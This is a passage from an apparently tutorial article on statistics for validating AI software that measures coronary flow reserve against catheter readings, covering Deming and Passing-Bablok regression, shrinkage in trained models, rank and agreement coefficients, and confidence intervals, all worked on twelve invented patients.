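| 4 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Infinite (all the error is in the software) | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The last row is ordinary regression. The first row is too, but with the catheter on the vertical axis and the fitted line then rearranged to put the catheter back on the horizontal axis. For these 12 points, the slope stays between 0.72 and 0.86, so it is less than 1 whichever δ we choose. It is much less certain that the slope would be below 1 in other patients. Leaving out patient 12 raises the slope at δ = 1 from 0.77 to 0.85, about as large a change as moving δ from 4 to 0.25.

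Anyone using software for Deming regression should check which error variance it puts in the numerator of the ratio. *A Novel Two-stage Deming Regression Framework with Applications to Association Analysis* (Duan, Cabrera and Sargsyan, 2024) uses the horizontal variable's, so its ratio of 4 corresponds to a δ of 0.25.

### Reading the intercept and slope

*Geometric View of Measurement Errors* (O'Driscoll and Ramirez, 2010) quotes Linnet's rule that an intercept significantly different from 0 indicates a constant difference between methods, and a slope significantly different from 1 indicates a proportional difference. For example, a scale that always reads 3 kg too high has an intercept of 3 kg and a slope of 1, while one that reads 10% too high has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.1.

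When the slope and intercept both differ from their ideal values, the intercept is easy to misread. The intercept of 0.33 is the value of the line at a CFR of zero, far below any patient's, so it does not mean that the software reads 0.33 too high. It makes more sense to calculate the bias at CFR values that matter. On the Deming line, the expected AI measurement is 1.48 at a true CFR of 1.5, 2.25 at 2.5, and 3.40 at 4.0. The software is therefore almost exactly right for the sickest patients but reads 0.6 too low for the healthiest. The single bias of −0.30 from the Bland-Altman analysis describes only patients near the middle of the range.

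Deming regression can't replace the limits of agreement, because the points can lie far from even a perfect line.

### Finding δ

Fontanari and Santos stress that different combinations of slope and error variance fit the same paired readings equally well, so δ has to come from another source.

Repeated readings by the same method are the best source for error variances, because the differences between them show the size of a single reading's error. The errors of 0.96 and 0.3 worked out earlier from Gallinoro and colleagues' paired readings correspond to error variances of 0.92 for bolus and 0.09 for continuous thermodilution. If the software's error variance were also 0.09, δ would be 1 against continuous thermodilution but only 0.1 against bolus. Averaging two catheter readings per patient halves the error variance of the catheter value and doubles δ.

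When there are no repeat measurements, researchers sometimes set δ to 1. Analyse-it's manual says this is acceptable if the readings range widely compared with the errors but, citing Linnet, warns that the estimates are otherwise biased. CFR by bolus thermodilution clearly doesn't meet this condition. With δ wrongly set to 1, unbiased software with an error variance of 0.09 would appear to have a slope of 0.67.

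Opinions differ on how much a wrong δ matters. *Statistical Conclusion Validity* cites work showing that the estimates hold up unless the guess is extremely wrong. Slopes tabulated by O'Driscoll and Ramirez show that the effect depends on the correlation between the methods. For two methods with equal spread, changing the assumed δ from 0.5 to 2 moves the slope from 1.09 to 0.92 at a correlation of 0.8, and from 1.57 to 0.64 at a correlation of 0.4. The correlation between bolus and continuous CFR was only 0.28 in the 175 patients described earlier. With equal spreads, the slope could then be anywhere from 0.28 to 3.6, depending on δ. *Pairwise Agreement Among Field-Based Body-Fat Estimation Methods in Physically Active Adults* had no repeat measurements, so the researchers ran the regression at five ratios from 0.25 to 4 and used the results only to test how much their assumption mattered.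 Other studies without repeats could do the same.

Many AI programs give the same result each time they analyse the same film, which would suggest an error variance of zero. Estimating the error variance therefore requires repeat films as well as repeat analyses. Even repeat films miss some errors, because overlapping vessels that cause an error in one film of a patient will probably cause a similar one in the next. These errors add to the scatter around the line but not to the differences between repeats, so the estimate of δ is too low and the Deming slope too high.

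In *Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison*, Hawkins and Kraker (2025) compared two vitamin D tests and found that the points scattered around the fitted line 2.5 times as widely as earlier studies of each test's precision implied. They say that this is not uncommon, and that it suggests their slope of 1.105 was too high.

Two methods need only the reference's error, not δ. The simpler one, which Fontanari and Santos recommend, corrects the flattening directly. In the example, the catheter readings have a variance of 13.42 ÷ 11 = 1.22. If 0.09 of that is error, the true values have a variance of 1.13, and the corrected slope is 0.72 × 1.22 ÷ 1.13 = 0.77. The same correction with the bolus error variance of 0.92 gives a slope of 2.9, which is impossible because no error variances could produce a slope above 0.86 from these data. The invented readings match each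 other too closely to have come from bolus injections.

The other way uses a second catheter reading as what economists call an instrumental variable. Vera-Valdés and Grivas (2024), in *Robust estimation of carbon dioxide airborne fraction under measurement errors*, faced a similar problem with carbon dioxide emissions, for which several imperfect estimates exist. Applied to CFR, their approach gives:

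slope = covariance of AI and second reading ÷ covariance of first and second readings

Random errors in the two catheter readings are unrelated, so they cancel out of both covariances on average. An error common to both readings, such as one caused by a badly placed wire, would not cancel.

### Weighted Deming and Passing-Bablok regression

The basic Deming model assumes that errors are the same size at every value, which is doubtful for CFR. CFR is a ratio of two transit times, so if each time is off by a typical percentage, CFR is too, and a reading of 5 is less precise in absolute terms than a reading of 1.5. The basic method still weights both readings equally, so the patients with the least precise readings can have the most influence on the slope.

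Weighted Deming regression gives less weight to less precise readings. Linnet's version assumes that the error is a constant percentage of the value. Hawkins and Kraker show that it also assumes, implicitly, that the true line is close to perfect equality, and that its estimates are biased when this is wrong. Their alternative uses a "precision profile", a formula for how the error variance changes with the true value μ:

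error variance = σ² + (κμ)²

Near zero the error has a constant size, σ, and at high values it is a constant percentage of the value, κ. If nobody has measured this error profile separately, the method can estimate it from the comparison data, provided that the two measurements' profiles have the same shape and the analyst supplies the ratio between them. In simulations with 100 samples, the slopes varied about as little with the estimated profile as with the true one.

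The vitamin D comparison suggests that a rough estimate of the error-variance ratio is often enough. The older test had between 12 and 31 times the error variance of the newer one. Hawkins and Kraker obtained a slope of 1.105 with the full profiles, 1.096 when they guessed a ratio of 25, and 1.086 when they assumed equal precision. But those two tests correlated at 0.95 over a wide range of concentrations, and a wrong ratio will usually matter more in CFR studies.

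Hawkins and Kraker (2026), in *Multiple Instrument Methods Comparison by Precision-weighted Deming Regression*, extended the method to several instruments. It compares each instrument with a consensus value, so no instrument has to be treated as the truth, and estimates each instrument's noise. This would suit a study that measured CFR with software, bolus thermodilution and continuous thermodilution in the same patients. However, the method requires independent errors, and the errors in two thermodilution readings from the same wire may be correlated.

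Passing-Bablok regression avoids most assumptions about the errors. Passing and Bablok (1983), in *A new biometrical procedure for testing the equality of measurements*, proposed drawing a line between every pair of points and taking the median of the slopes, with a small adjustment for steep negative slopes so that the result doesn't depend on which method is on which axis. The 12 invented patients form 66 pairs, which give a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0.50. A few extreme readings barely affect the median slope but can change a Deming line a lot.

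Passing–Bablok regression also makes an implicit assumption about δ. It works properly only if the two methods' errors are in the same proportion as their scales, so when the slope is near 1, both methods must be equally noisy. Hawkins and Kraker note that it performs less well when correlation is low or the methods differ in precision. Passing and Bablok (1984) themselves reported in *Comparison of several regression procedures for method comparison studies* that its reliability depends on the precision of the methods and the distribution and number of samples. It is therefore poorly suited to comparing software with bolus thermodilution.

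### Trained models predict averages

These methods all assume that the AI measurement equals the true value, perhaps shifted or scaled, plus random error. A model trained on invasive readings works differently, because training usually minimises the average squared difference between the model's output and the reading. Suppose a model cannot distinguish the angiograms of three patients whose CFRs are 2, 3 and 4. The output with the smallest average squared error is 3 for all of them, which is too high for the first patient and too low for the last. If the images contained no information about CFR, the best model by this measure would return the average CFR for every patient.

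The model's readings therefore vary less than the true values, and its errors depend on the true value, tending to be positive when CFR is low and negative when it is high. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, prove for linear models that the slope of the predictions on the true values equals R², the share of the variance that the inputs explain. The same algebra applies to any model that returns the correct average CFR for each image.

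Suppose that true CFR has a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and that the image explains 64% of its variance. The best possible predictor then has a variance of 0.64, and its covariance with the true value is also 0.64. Even against a perfect reference, the ordinary slope is 0.64 and the Deming slope at δ = 1 is:

[0.64 − 1 + √((−0.36)² + 4 × 0.64²)] ÷ (2 × 0.64) = 0.76

No program could do better with these images. Regressing the reference on the AI measurement gives a slope of 0.64 ÷ 0.64 = 1, because patients with an AI reading of 2.0 have an average CFR of 2.0. The next table compares this predictor with other cases. All of them have the same spread of true values except the invented patients.

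| Case | Slope, AI on reference | Deming slope, δ = 1 | Slope, reference on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor from an image that explains 64%, perfect reference | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Software that always reads 24% low, perfect reference | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| Unbiased software and unbiased reference, each with an error of 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Perfect software, bolus reference | 0.52 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
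| The 12 invented patients | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.17 |

The best predictor and the software that always reads 24% low have the same Deming slope. The reverse regression distinguishes them, so both slopes are worth reporting. But the reverse regression can't distinguish the best predictor from perfect software compared with a noisy reference, because its slope is 1.00 in both cases. If true CFR had a standard deviation of 0.8 and the catheter an error of 0.6, perfect software would produce the same variances and covariance as the best predictor does against a perfect reference. Only repeated catheter readings could show whether the software was shrinking its estimates or the catheter was adding noise.

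### How strong the shrinkage is in practice

The shrinkage appears in every common type of model. In *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, Lee and Chen (2024) trained four standard methods on 100 simulated cases and tested them on 100 new ones, repeating this 100 times. When the true relationship was a simple linear one, the average slopes of predicted on actual values in the new cases were 0.61, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.25. XGBoost, which had the slope of 0.32, had a slope of 0.98 on its training cases, so checking only the training cases would have missed almost all of the problem. Researchers who estimate "brain age" from scans know the effect well, because their models underestimate the ages of older people and overestimate those of younger people.

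More training data can reduce the part of the shrinkage that comes from an imperfectly fitted model, but it cannot add information that the image lacks. Ting shows that noise in a model's inputs is enough to cause shrinkage, even with perfect training labels and evenly spread training cases. The predictions shrank by 1% when the noise was a tenth of the spread of the true signal, and by half when the two were equal.

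Shrinkage pulls readings towards the average of the training patients, so software can become biased when it moves to a hospital with a different average. If the predictor in the example, trained on patients with a mean CFR of 3.0, were used in a clinic where the mean was 2.0, it would return 2.36 on average. That is a bias of +0.36, even though the predictor had no bias in its original validation study.

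A slope below 1 for a trained model therefore partly reflects how much information the images contain. Whether it does harm depends on how the readings are used. A doctor who has only the AI reading can take it at face value, as with Hopkins's calibrated instrument, as long as the patient resembles those in the training data. But the software will miss some people at the extremes. If values are normally distributed, 16% of the patients in the example have a true CFR below 2.0, but the software would put only 11% below that threshold. Shrinkage also affects comparisons between groups. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025), a study of poverty estimates from satellite images, explains that it pulls the averages of treated and untreated groups closer together. A trial that used a shrunken CFR to measure a drug's effect could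 underestimate that effect.

Developers can remove the shrinkage, but this makes the errors more spread out. Stretching the example's readings away from the mean by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.64 gives a slope of 1 but raises the standard deviation of the errors from 0.60 to 0.75, which widens the limits of agreement from ±1.18 to ±1.47. Lee and Chen (2024) built the correction into training and found the same trade-off. For one method, the lasso, the correction brought the slope on new cases to within 0.1 of 1 but increased the typical error from 0.56 to 0.68. One study may therefore report narrow limits of agreement and another a slope near 1 for the same model with different settings.

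One way to avoid this is to divide the scatter around the line by the slope. *Comparing evaluation of quantitative imaging methods using reference standards vs. regression-without-truth-based technique* (2026) ranks imaging methods by this noise-to-slope ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.75 both before and after stretching, so a developer can't improve it by rescaling the output.

### Models fitted to one patient at a time

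PUNCH fits each patient's films separately, without using other patients' CFR. The fitting therefore does not favor values near the average, and PUNCH's readings need not vary less than the true values. If δ is correct, a Deming slope below 1 for such a program would suggest a real proportional bias, which could occur, for example, if the artery widens at maximal flow.

This is not guaranteed, because a fit to a blurred or short film may end up near the value its starting settings favour. If those settings are the same for every patient, the estimates will cluster much as a trained model's do. Simulated films with known velocities can test for this. Hybrid programs, such as the CT model trained on 12,000 computer-generated artery trees, are more like trained models. Their estimates are likely to shrink towards the average of the simulated arteries, even though a physical calculation produced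 every value they learned from.

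## Spearman and other correlation coefficients

Spearman correlation (ρ) measures only how well the software's ranking of patients matches the ranking from the invasive reference. Software that shrinks its estimates towards the average, or always reads 24% low, can still rank patients correctly by CFR. Charles Spearman introduced the measure in 1904, and validation studies still often report it as a headline figure.

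### Ranking the 12 patients

To calculate ρ, rank the patients from lowest to highest by each method, then subtract one rank from the other.

| Invented patient | Catheter rank | AI rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | +2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | +3 | 9 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
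| 9 | 9 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | +1 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 32. With n patients and no tied readings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 192 ÷ 1,716 = 0.89

Spearman's ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly opposite. It equals Pearson's r, the usual correlation coefficient, calculated on the ranks instead of the readings. Patients with the same reading share the average of their ranks, and it is then safer to calculate r on the ranks directly.

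Pearson's r is 1 only when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, an example from *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value*. Spearman's ρ is 1 whenever one quantity always rises with the other, even along a curve. The readings had a Pearson's r of 0.92 and a Spearman's ρ of 0.89, but the gap means little because the two coefficients measure different kinds of association and their values are not comparable, according to *Preoperative risk stratification models fail to predict hospital cost*.

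Kendall's τ is another rank coefficient and is easier to interpret. Of the 66 possible pairs of patients, the software and the catheter put 57 in the same order and 9 in the opposite order. τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, (57 − 9) ÷ 66 = 0.73.

### What a high ρ can hide

Halving every AI reading leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so ρ is still 0.89. But the software now gives patient 12 a CFR of 1.95, compared with 5.0 from the catheter. All 12 AI readings are also below 2.0, the lower of the two common cut-offs, although only three of the catheter readings are.

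The original AI readings also misclassify three of the 12 patients at this cut-off, despite a ρ of 0.89. Patient 3 has 1.8 by catheter and 2.0 by software, so the software misses an abnormal result. Patients 4 and 7 have 2.0 and 2.6 by catheter but 1.6 and 1.9 by software, so the software wrongly classifies them as abnormal.

One defence of ρ is that the software could have its own cut-off. A cut-off of 1.0 would undo the halving. For the original readings, a cut-off of 1.5 would misclassify only patient 3. This is reasonable if researchers choose the cut-off in one group of patients and test it in another, but they would then need to report how well it classifies patients, which ρ doesn't measure.

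In 2003, Bland and Altman gave examples of disagreement that a correlation coefficient would miss. Two X-ray methods of measuring bone density in the arm had an r of 0.98, although one read higher in nearly every patient. Ultrasound and MRI measurements of the volume of 40 kidneys differed by about 25% on average. PUNCH, which estimates CFR from angiograms, had a ρ of 0.89 against bolus thermodilution in the 20 patients whom Thakur and colleagues studied, but its reading differed from the catheter's by more than 20% in half of them.

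It is also hard to say what counts as a high correlation. Bland and Altman described a study in which readings from two breath-flow meters had a correlation of 0.992. The researchers then connected the meters in series, so that both measured the same breath, and reported a "material improvement" to 0.996.

### A wider range of patients raises the correlation

Ranking the patients doesn't remove the dependence on range. Among patients 4 to 9, ρ falls from 0.89 to 0.49, much as r did.

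In a simulation, Bland and Altman (2003) showed that r falls when the range of true values narrows, even if measurement error stays the same. They generated true values for 100 people and added random errors of the same typical size to make two sets of measurements. Over the whole group, r was 0.86, but it was 0.60 in people with low true values and 0.62 in those with high ones.

If neither method has a proportional bias and their errors are independent, the expected correlation depends only on the variances of the true values and of the two methods' errors:

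r = σ²_true ÷ √((σ²_true + σ²_AI)(σ²_true + σ²_ref))

The next table assumes unbiased software with an error of 0.3 and the catheter errors estimated earlier, 0.3 for continuous thermodilution and 0.96 for bolus.

| Standard deviation of true CFR | r against continuous thermodilution | r against bolus thermodilution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
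| **Limits of agreement in every row** | **±0.83** | **±1.97** |

The software is equally accurate in every row. Noise in the reference also limits how high r can be. With a standard deviation of 1.0, even perfect software would have an expected r of 0.72 against bolus thermodilution.

Recruiting extra patients with extreme values is a good way to test a method over its full range, but it can considerably widen the spread of the measured values. In one comparison of ultrasound estimates of fetal weight with birthweight, the birthweights had a standard deviation of 1,050 g, compared with 560 g in an unselected British sample.

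A method can look bad in a subgroup because the subgroup covers a narrow range of values. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, describe a study of 150 adults with diabetes in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The researchers found little or no correlation in patients with an index between 25 and 35, and concluded that measuring the waist was especially important in that group. Bland and Altman replied that any narrow band of values would give a weaker correlation. Readers could make the same mistake with an FFR study that reports a separate r for narrowings near the 0.80 threshold.

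### What the p-value tests

The p-value for ρ comes from testing the hypothesis that the two methods have no association. If that were true, every possible order of the AI readings would be equally likely. Twelve readings have 479,001,600 possible orders. A computer can check them all, or a large random sample, and count how many give a ρ at least as far from zero as 0.89. Fewer than one in 1,000 do, so p is below 0.001.

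A significant p-value for Spearman's ρ rules out only software whose readings are unrelated to CFR. A variable that only loosely tracks disease, such as age, could also reach significance in a large enough study. With 12 patients, a ρ of about 0.59 gives a p-value below 0.05, and with 100 patients a ρ of 0.20 does. PUNCH had a p-value below 0.000001, but its limits of agreement were −1.25 and 0.63, so a CFR of 3.0 could be read as 1.8.

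A small p-value doesn't mean that the study has measured ρ precisely either, and with 12 patients the plausible range is wide.

### Why small studies use ranks

A single failed reading can distort Pearson's r much more than Spearman's ρ. If the software loses track of the artery in one film and gives patient 1 a CFR of 9.0 instead of 1.4, Pearson's r drops from 0.92 to −0.07. ρ drops only to 0.43, because the highest rank is 12 however extreme the reading is.

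Using ranks also avoids the assumption that readings follow a normal distribution, which the usual p-value for r requires. CFR is a ratio and often has a long tail of high values. Twelve readings are too few to check the distribution's shape, but the shuffling test works for any shape.

However, ranking discards the size of the errors. If the same tracking failure happened in patient 12, the AI reading would be 9.0 instead of 3.9, while the catheter reading is 5.0. Patient 12 already has the highest rank, so ρ would stay at 0.89, but the limits of agreement would widen from 0.92 to 2.5 on either side of the bias. If a study reported only ρ, readers could not detect the failure.

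*Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* advises care when applying conclusions about ranks to the original data. It describes Kendall's τ as more robust to extreme values than Spearman's ρ. It also suggests transforming the data, for example with logarithms, and then using Pearson's r, though this too changes the scale.

### When the two methods have different units

Rank correlation is a good choice when the AI model and the catheter measure different quantities, such as a volume in millilitres and a pressure in mmHg. Agreement cannot be assessed between such measurements, so only their association can be tested.

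Sharkey, Taylor and colleagues (2022) trained software to outline the heart's chambers, their muscle and the large vessels on chest CT scans (*Fully automatic cardiac four chamber and great vessel segmentation*). They tested it in 100 patients with suspected pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs), all of whom had a catheter measurement within 48 hours of the scan. The right ventricle pumps blood into those arteries, and its muscle thickens when the pressure is high. The researchers used rank correlation because the relationships between volume and pressure were not linear.

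| CT measurement | Catheter pressure | ρ, radiologist's outline | ρ, software's outline (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ventricular muscle volume | Lung artery | 0.68 | 0.70 (0.57 to 0.78) |
| Right ventricular cavity volume | Lung artery | 0.54 | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.69) |
| Ratio of lung artery to aorta diameter | Lung artery | 0.50 | 0.37 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| Left atrial volume | Wedge | 0.57 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.70) |
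| Left ventricular cavity volume | Wedge | 0.23 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.46) |

Correlations with the same pressure can be compared fairly because they come from the same patients and therefore cover the same range. They suggest that right ventricular muscle volume tracks lung artery pressure better than the diameter ratio, which radiologists measure now. The values may not carry over to other hospitals. Average lung artery pressure in these patients ranged from 17 to 78 mmHg, and only 12 of the 100 did not have pulmonary hypertension. In a group with mostly normal pressures, ρ would probably be lower.

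Even the strongest correlation, a ρ of 0.70, leaves a lot of uncertainty about one patient. The pressures had a standard deviation of 14 mmHg. If the relationship were linear with normal scatter, knowing a patient's muscle volume would reduce this to about 10 mmHg, so a prediction could still be 20 mmHg out.

Bland and Altman recommend reporting a 95% prediction interval when the two measurements have different units. Researchers fit a regression that predicts the old measurement from the new one, then calculate the interval that should contain the old measurement for 95% of individual patients. The interval is in the units of the old measurement, so doctors can judge it much as they would judge limits of agreement. In the 2003 simulation, it extended about 2.85 units either side of the prediction, almost the same as the limits of agreement of −2.92 and 2.80.

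### Agreement in one number

Some coefficients look like a correlation but also penalise bias. Lawrence Lin proposed the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) in 1989. Vallejos gives the formula:

CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of AI + variance of reference + bias²)

For the 12 patients, the CCC is 2 × 0.875 ÷ (0.749 + 1.220 + 0.090) = 0.85. It also equals r multiplied by a factor, here 0.93, that falls below 1 when the two methods have different averages or different spreads.

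The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between patients. It has several versions. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement between single readings, so a constant bias lowers it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of judges who score written answers, gives the formula for n patients and k methods (answers and judges in the original):

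ICC(2,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) ÷ (MS_R + (k − 1)MS_E + (k ÷ n)(MS_C − MS_E))

Each MS is a mean square from an analysis of variance. MS_R reflects differences between patients (1.860 in the example), MS_C reflects differences between the methods' averages (0.540), and MS_E reflects the remaining variation (0.109). The resulting intraclass correlation coefficient is 0.86. A "consistency" version that ignores constant bias gives 0.89, so researchers need to report which version they used.

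The next table shows how each statistic responds when the AI readings are halved and when the study includes only the six patients in the middle of the range.

| Statistic | All 12 patients | AI readings halved | Patients 4 to 9 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| CCC | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Limits of agreement | −1.22 to 0.62 | −2.93 to −0.07 | −1.19 to 0.49 |
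| Patients with readings 0.5 or less apart | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

The CCC and ICC reflect the halving, but r and ρ do not. However, the CCC and ICC also fall by half or more in the middle group, where the limits of agreement hardly change.

Barnhart, Yow and colleagues (2014), in *Choice of agreement indices for assessing and improving measurement reproducibility*, found the same problem in real data. Two readers measured the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, on ten heart ultrasounds from each of two studies. The ICC was 0.94 in one study and 0.71 in the other, yet the differences between readers had a larger standard deviation in the study with the higher ICC (4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4). One reader's values ranged from 22% to 66% in that study, but only from 56% to 69% in the other. For the same readings,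 ρ is 0.99 in the study with the higher ICC and 0.68 in the other.

Barnhart and colleagues therefore warn against comparing ICCs between studies of different populations, and against labels that call any value above 0.81 "almost perfect". They also show how to turn an ICC back into the original units. If there is no bias, 95% of paired readings should differ by no more than:

2.77 × (standard deviation of the readings) × √(1 − ICC)

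This gives about 10 percentage points for the study with the ICC of 0.94 and 6.4 for the other. (Barnhart and colleagues calculated 7.2 for the former, but they put 0.97 into the formula instead of the 0.94 they had reported.)

Sharkey and colleagues appropriately used ICC(2,1) to compare the software's volumes with a radiologist's in 24 patients. Every structure had an ICC of at least 0.87, but the 95% confidence interval for left ventricular muscle ran from 0.02 to 0.97, which is almost uninformative. Many studies omit such intervals. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) examined 21 studies that drew conclusions from ICCs of repeated measurements, and only five gave confidence or credible intervals.

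*Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data* points out that the CCC is a single number, which is convenient when nobody can say how large a difference would matter. In the tutorial's example, a study of patients with the lung disease COPD, the CCC was 0.68. The tutorial notes that it can be very hard to tell whether a CCC is large enough, partly because it is not in the units of the measurement.

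After reviewing nine measures of agreement, Barnhart and colleagues preferred the share of patients whose two readings differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance. The last row of the table shows this share for a margin of 0.5. It is two-thirds in both the full group and the middle six, and it falls sharply when the readings are halved. Vallejos calls it the probability of agreement and cites a guideline of at least 95%. Meeting that target depends on the reference as well as the software, since even perfect software would come within 0.5 of a single bolus reading in only about 40% of patients.

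## What twelve patients can and cannot establish

All the statistics in the previous three sections come from the same 12 invented patients, so they are all imprecise. The next table gives a confidence interval for each. The first published comparison of one angiogram-based CFR program with a catheter also included 12 patients, so these intervals have a practical use.

| Statistic | Estimate from 12 patients | 95% confidence interval |
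|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.30 | −0.60 to 0.00 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Lower limit of agreement | −1.22 | −1.74 to −0.69 |
| Upper limit of agreement | 0.62 | 0.09 to 1.14 |
| Deming slope (δ = 1) | 0.77 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.89 | 0.57 to 0.97 |

### The bias and the spread

The interval for the bias needs only the standard deviation of the differences, s, and the number of patients, n:

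bias ± t × s ÷ √n

For 12 patients, t is 2.20, which is larger than the usual 1.96 because s is an estimate. It falls towards 1.96 as n grows. The interval extends 2.20 × 0.467 ÷ √12 = 0.30 on either side of −0.30. Its upper end is −0.003 before rounding, so the software's low reading is only just statistically significant. The data fit a program with almost no bias about as well as one that reads 0.6 too low.

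The standard deviation is harder to pin down. Christensen, Bøgsted and Borgbjerg (2025), in *A statistical note on extending Christensen's limits of agreement with the mean*, use an exact interval based on the chi-square distribution, which describes how much a variance varies from sample to sample. For the differences between two methods, its ends are:

s × √((n − 1) ÷ χ²)

For 12 patients, the two χ² values are 21.9 and 3.82, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.70 times the estimate. The software could therefore be 70% less precise than it appears in these patients, but is unlikely to be more than about 30% more precise.

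### How far out the limits could be

Each limit of agreement combines the bias and 1.96 standard deviations, so it inherits the uncertainty of both. The variance of the estimated bias is s² ÷ n. The variance of the estimated standard deviation is about s² ÷ 2(n − 1), which the multiplier of 1.96 increases by a factor of 1.96². If the differences follow a normal distribution, the two errors are independent and their variances add up:

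standard error of a limit = s × √(1 ÷ n + 1.96² ÷ 2(n − 1))

For the 12 patients, the standard error of each limit is 0.508 standard deviations, or 0.24 in CFR units. Multiplying by 2.20 gives a confidence interval that extends 0.52 on either side of each limit. At the outer ends of these intervals, the software could read 1.74 below the catheter in some patients and 1.14 above it in others.

This approximation, from Bland and Altman, extends the interval equally on both sides of the estimated limit, although the sample standard deviation is more likely to be much too small than much too large. Carkeet (2015), in *Exact Parametric Confidence Intervals for Bland-Altman Limits of Agreement*, calculates intervals that account for this. For one limit in a study of 12, the confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 3.53 standard deviations from the estimated bias. Carkeet also gives multipliers for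 the two limits as a pair, 1.43 and 3.48, which he recommends for most studies because readers usually want to know where 95% of all differences lie.

| Method | Lower limit of agreement | Upper limit of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bland and Altman's approximation | −1.74 to −0.69 | 0.09 to 1.14 |
| Exact, each limit separately | −1.95 to −0.87 | 0.27 to 1.35 |
| Exact, both limits as a pair | −1.93 to −0.97 | 0.37 to 1.33 |

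The exact intervals are about as wide as the approximate ones but lie further from the bias, so the approximate intervals make the software look more accurate than they should. Shieh (2018), in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman’s approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement*, simulated 10,000 samples to check how often each kind of interval contains the true limit. With samples of 10, the approximate 95% intervals contained it about 93% of the time, but nearly all the misses were on the same side. In about 7% of samples, instead of the intended 2.5%, the true limit was further from the bias than the interval reached. The exact method missed about equally often on both sides. With samples of 200, the approximate method's overall coverage was close to 95%, though its misses were still unevenly split.

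A study of 12 patients gives a clear answer only when the acceptable difference is very small or very large. If doctors need the software to be within 0.5 of the catheter, it fails, because even the inner ends of the paired intervals, −0.97 and 0.37, extend beyond −0.5. If they can tolerate a difference of 2.0, it passes, because the outer ends, −1.93 and 1.33, are within that limit. If the tolerance is 1.0, the result is unclear, because the inner ends are within the limit but the outer ends are not.

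The half-width of the interval around a limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients. The next table uses the approximate formula.

| Patients | Half-width, in standard deviations of the differences | Half-width in CFR units, with the invented patients' spread |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.12 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
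| 200 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

If the reference is a single bolus reading, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 even for good software, so the half-widths in the middle column can be read as CFR units. With twelve patients, each limit of agreement would be known to within about 1.1, which is nearly half of the 2.5 cut-off.

Carkeet added confidence intervals to some published studies to see whether their conclusions held. One study of 18 people concluded that repeated readings of blood oxygen in the retina agreed better in arteries than in veins. The upper limits of agreement were 10.1 percentage points for arteries and 15.0 for veins, but their confidence intervals overlapped (7.8 to 15.5 and 11.4 to 23.6), so he thought the claim was difficult to sustain. Comparisons of two CFR programs from separate small studies need the same caution.

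### Why all 12 points lie inside the limits

All 12 invented patients lie within the limits of agreement, but such limits always contain most of the points used to calculate them. Silveira and colleagues give the share as between 73% and 100%, whatever the distribution of the differences.

With 12 patients, at most two points can lie outside the limits of agreement, however inaccurate the software is. By the definition of the standard deviation, the squared distances of the 12 points from the bias add up to 11 times the variance. Each point outside the limits contributes at least 1.96², or 3.84, times the variance, so three would contribute at least 11.5 times the variance, which is more than the total. Even if all the AI readings are halved, 11 of the 12 points still lie inside the new limits of −2.93 and −0.07.

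Limits of agreement are tested more fairly on new patients than on the patients used to calculate them. If the differences are normally distributed, 95% limits calculated from 12 patients contain on average about 97% of those patients' differences but only about 91% of future ones. To contain 95% of future patients on average, the limits have to widen from −1.22 and 0.62 to −1.37 and 0.77.

None of the 12 patients had a gross failure either, such as the software losing track of the artery. Suppose that it fails in a share p of all patients. The chance of seeing no failures in 12 patients is (1 − p)¹², and this drops to 5% when p is 22%:

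1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22

A failure rate as high as 22% is therefore compatible with no failures in 12 patients. A study needs 59 patients without a failure to lower this upper bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

The same problem affects the number of patients the two methods classify differently. At the 2.5 cut-off, they disagreed on three of 12 (25%), with an exact 95% confidence interval of 5% to 57%.

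### The slope and the ranking

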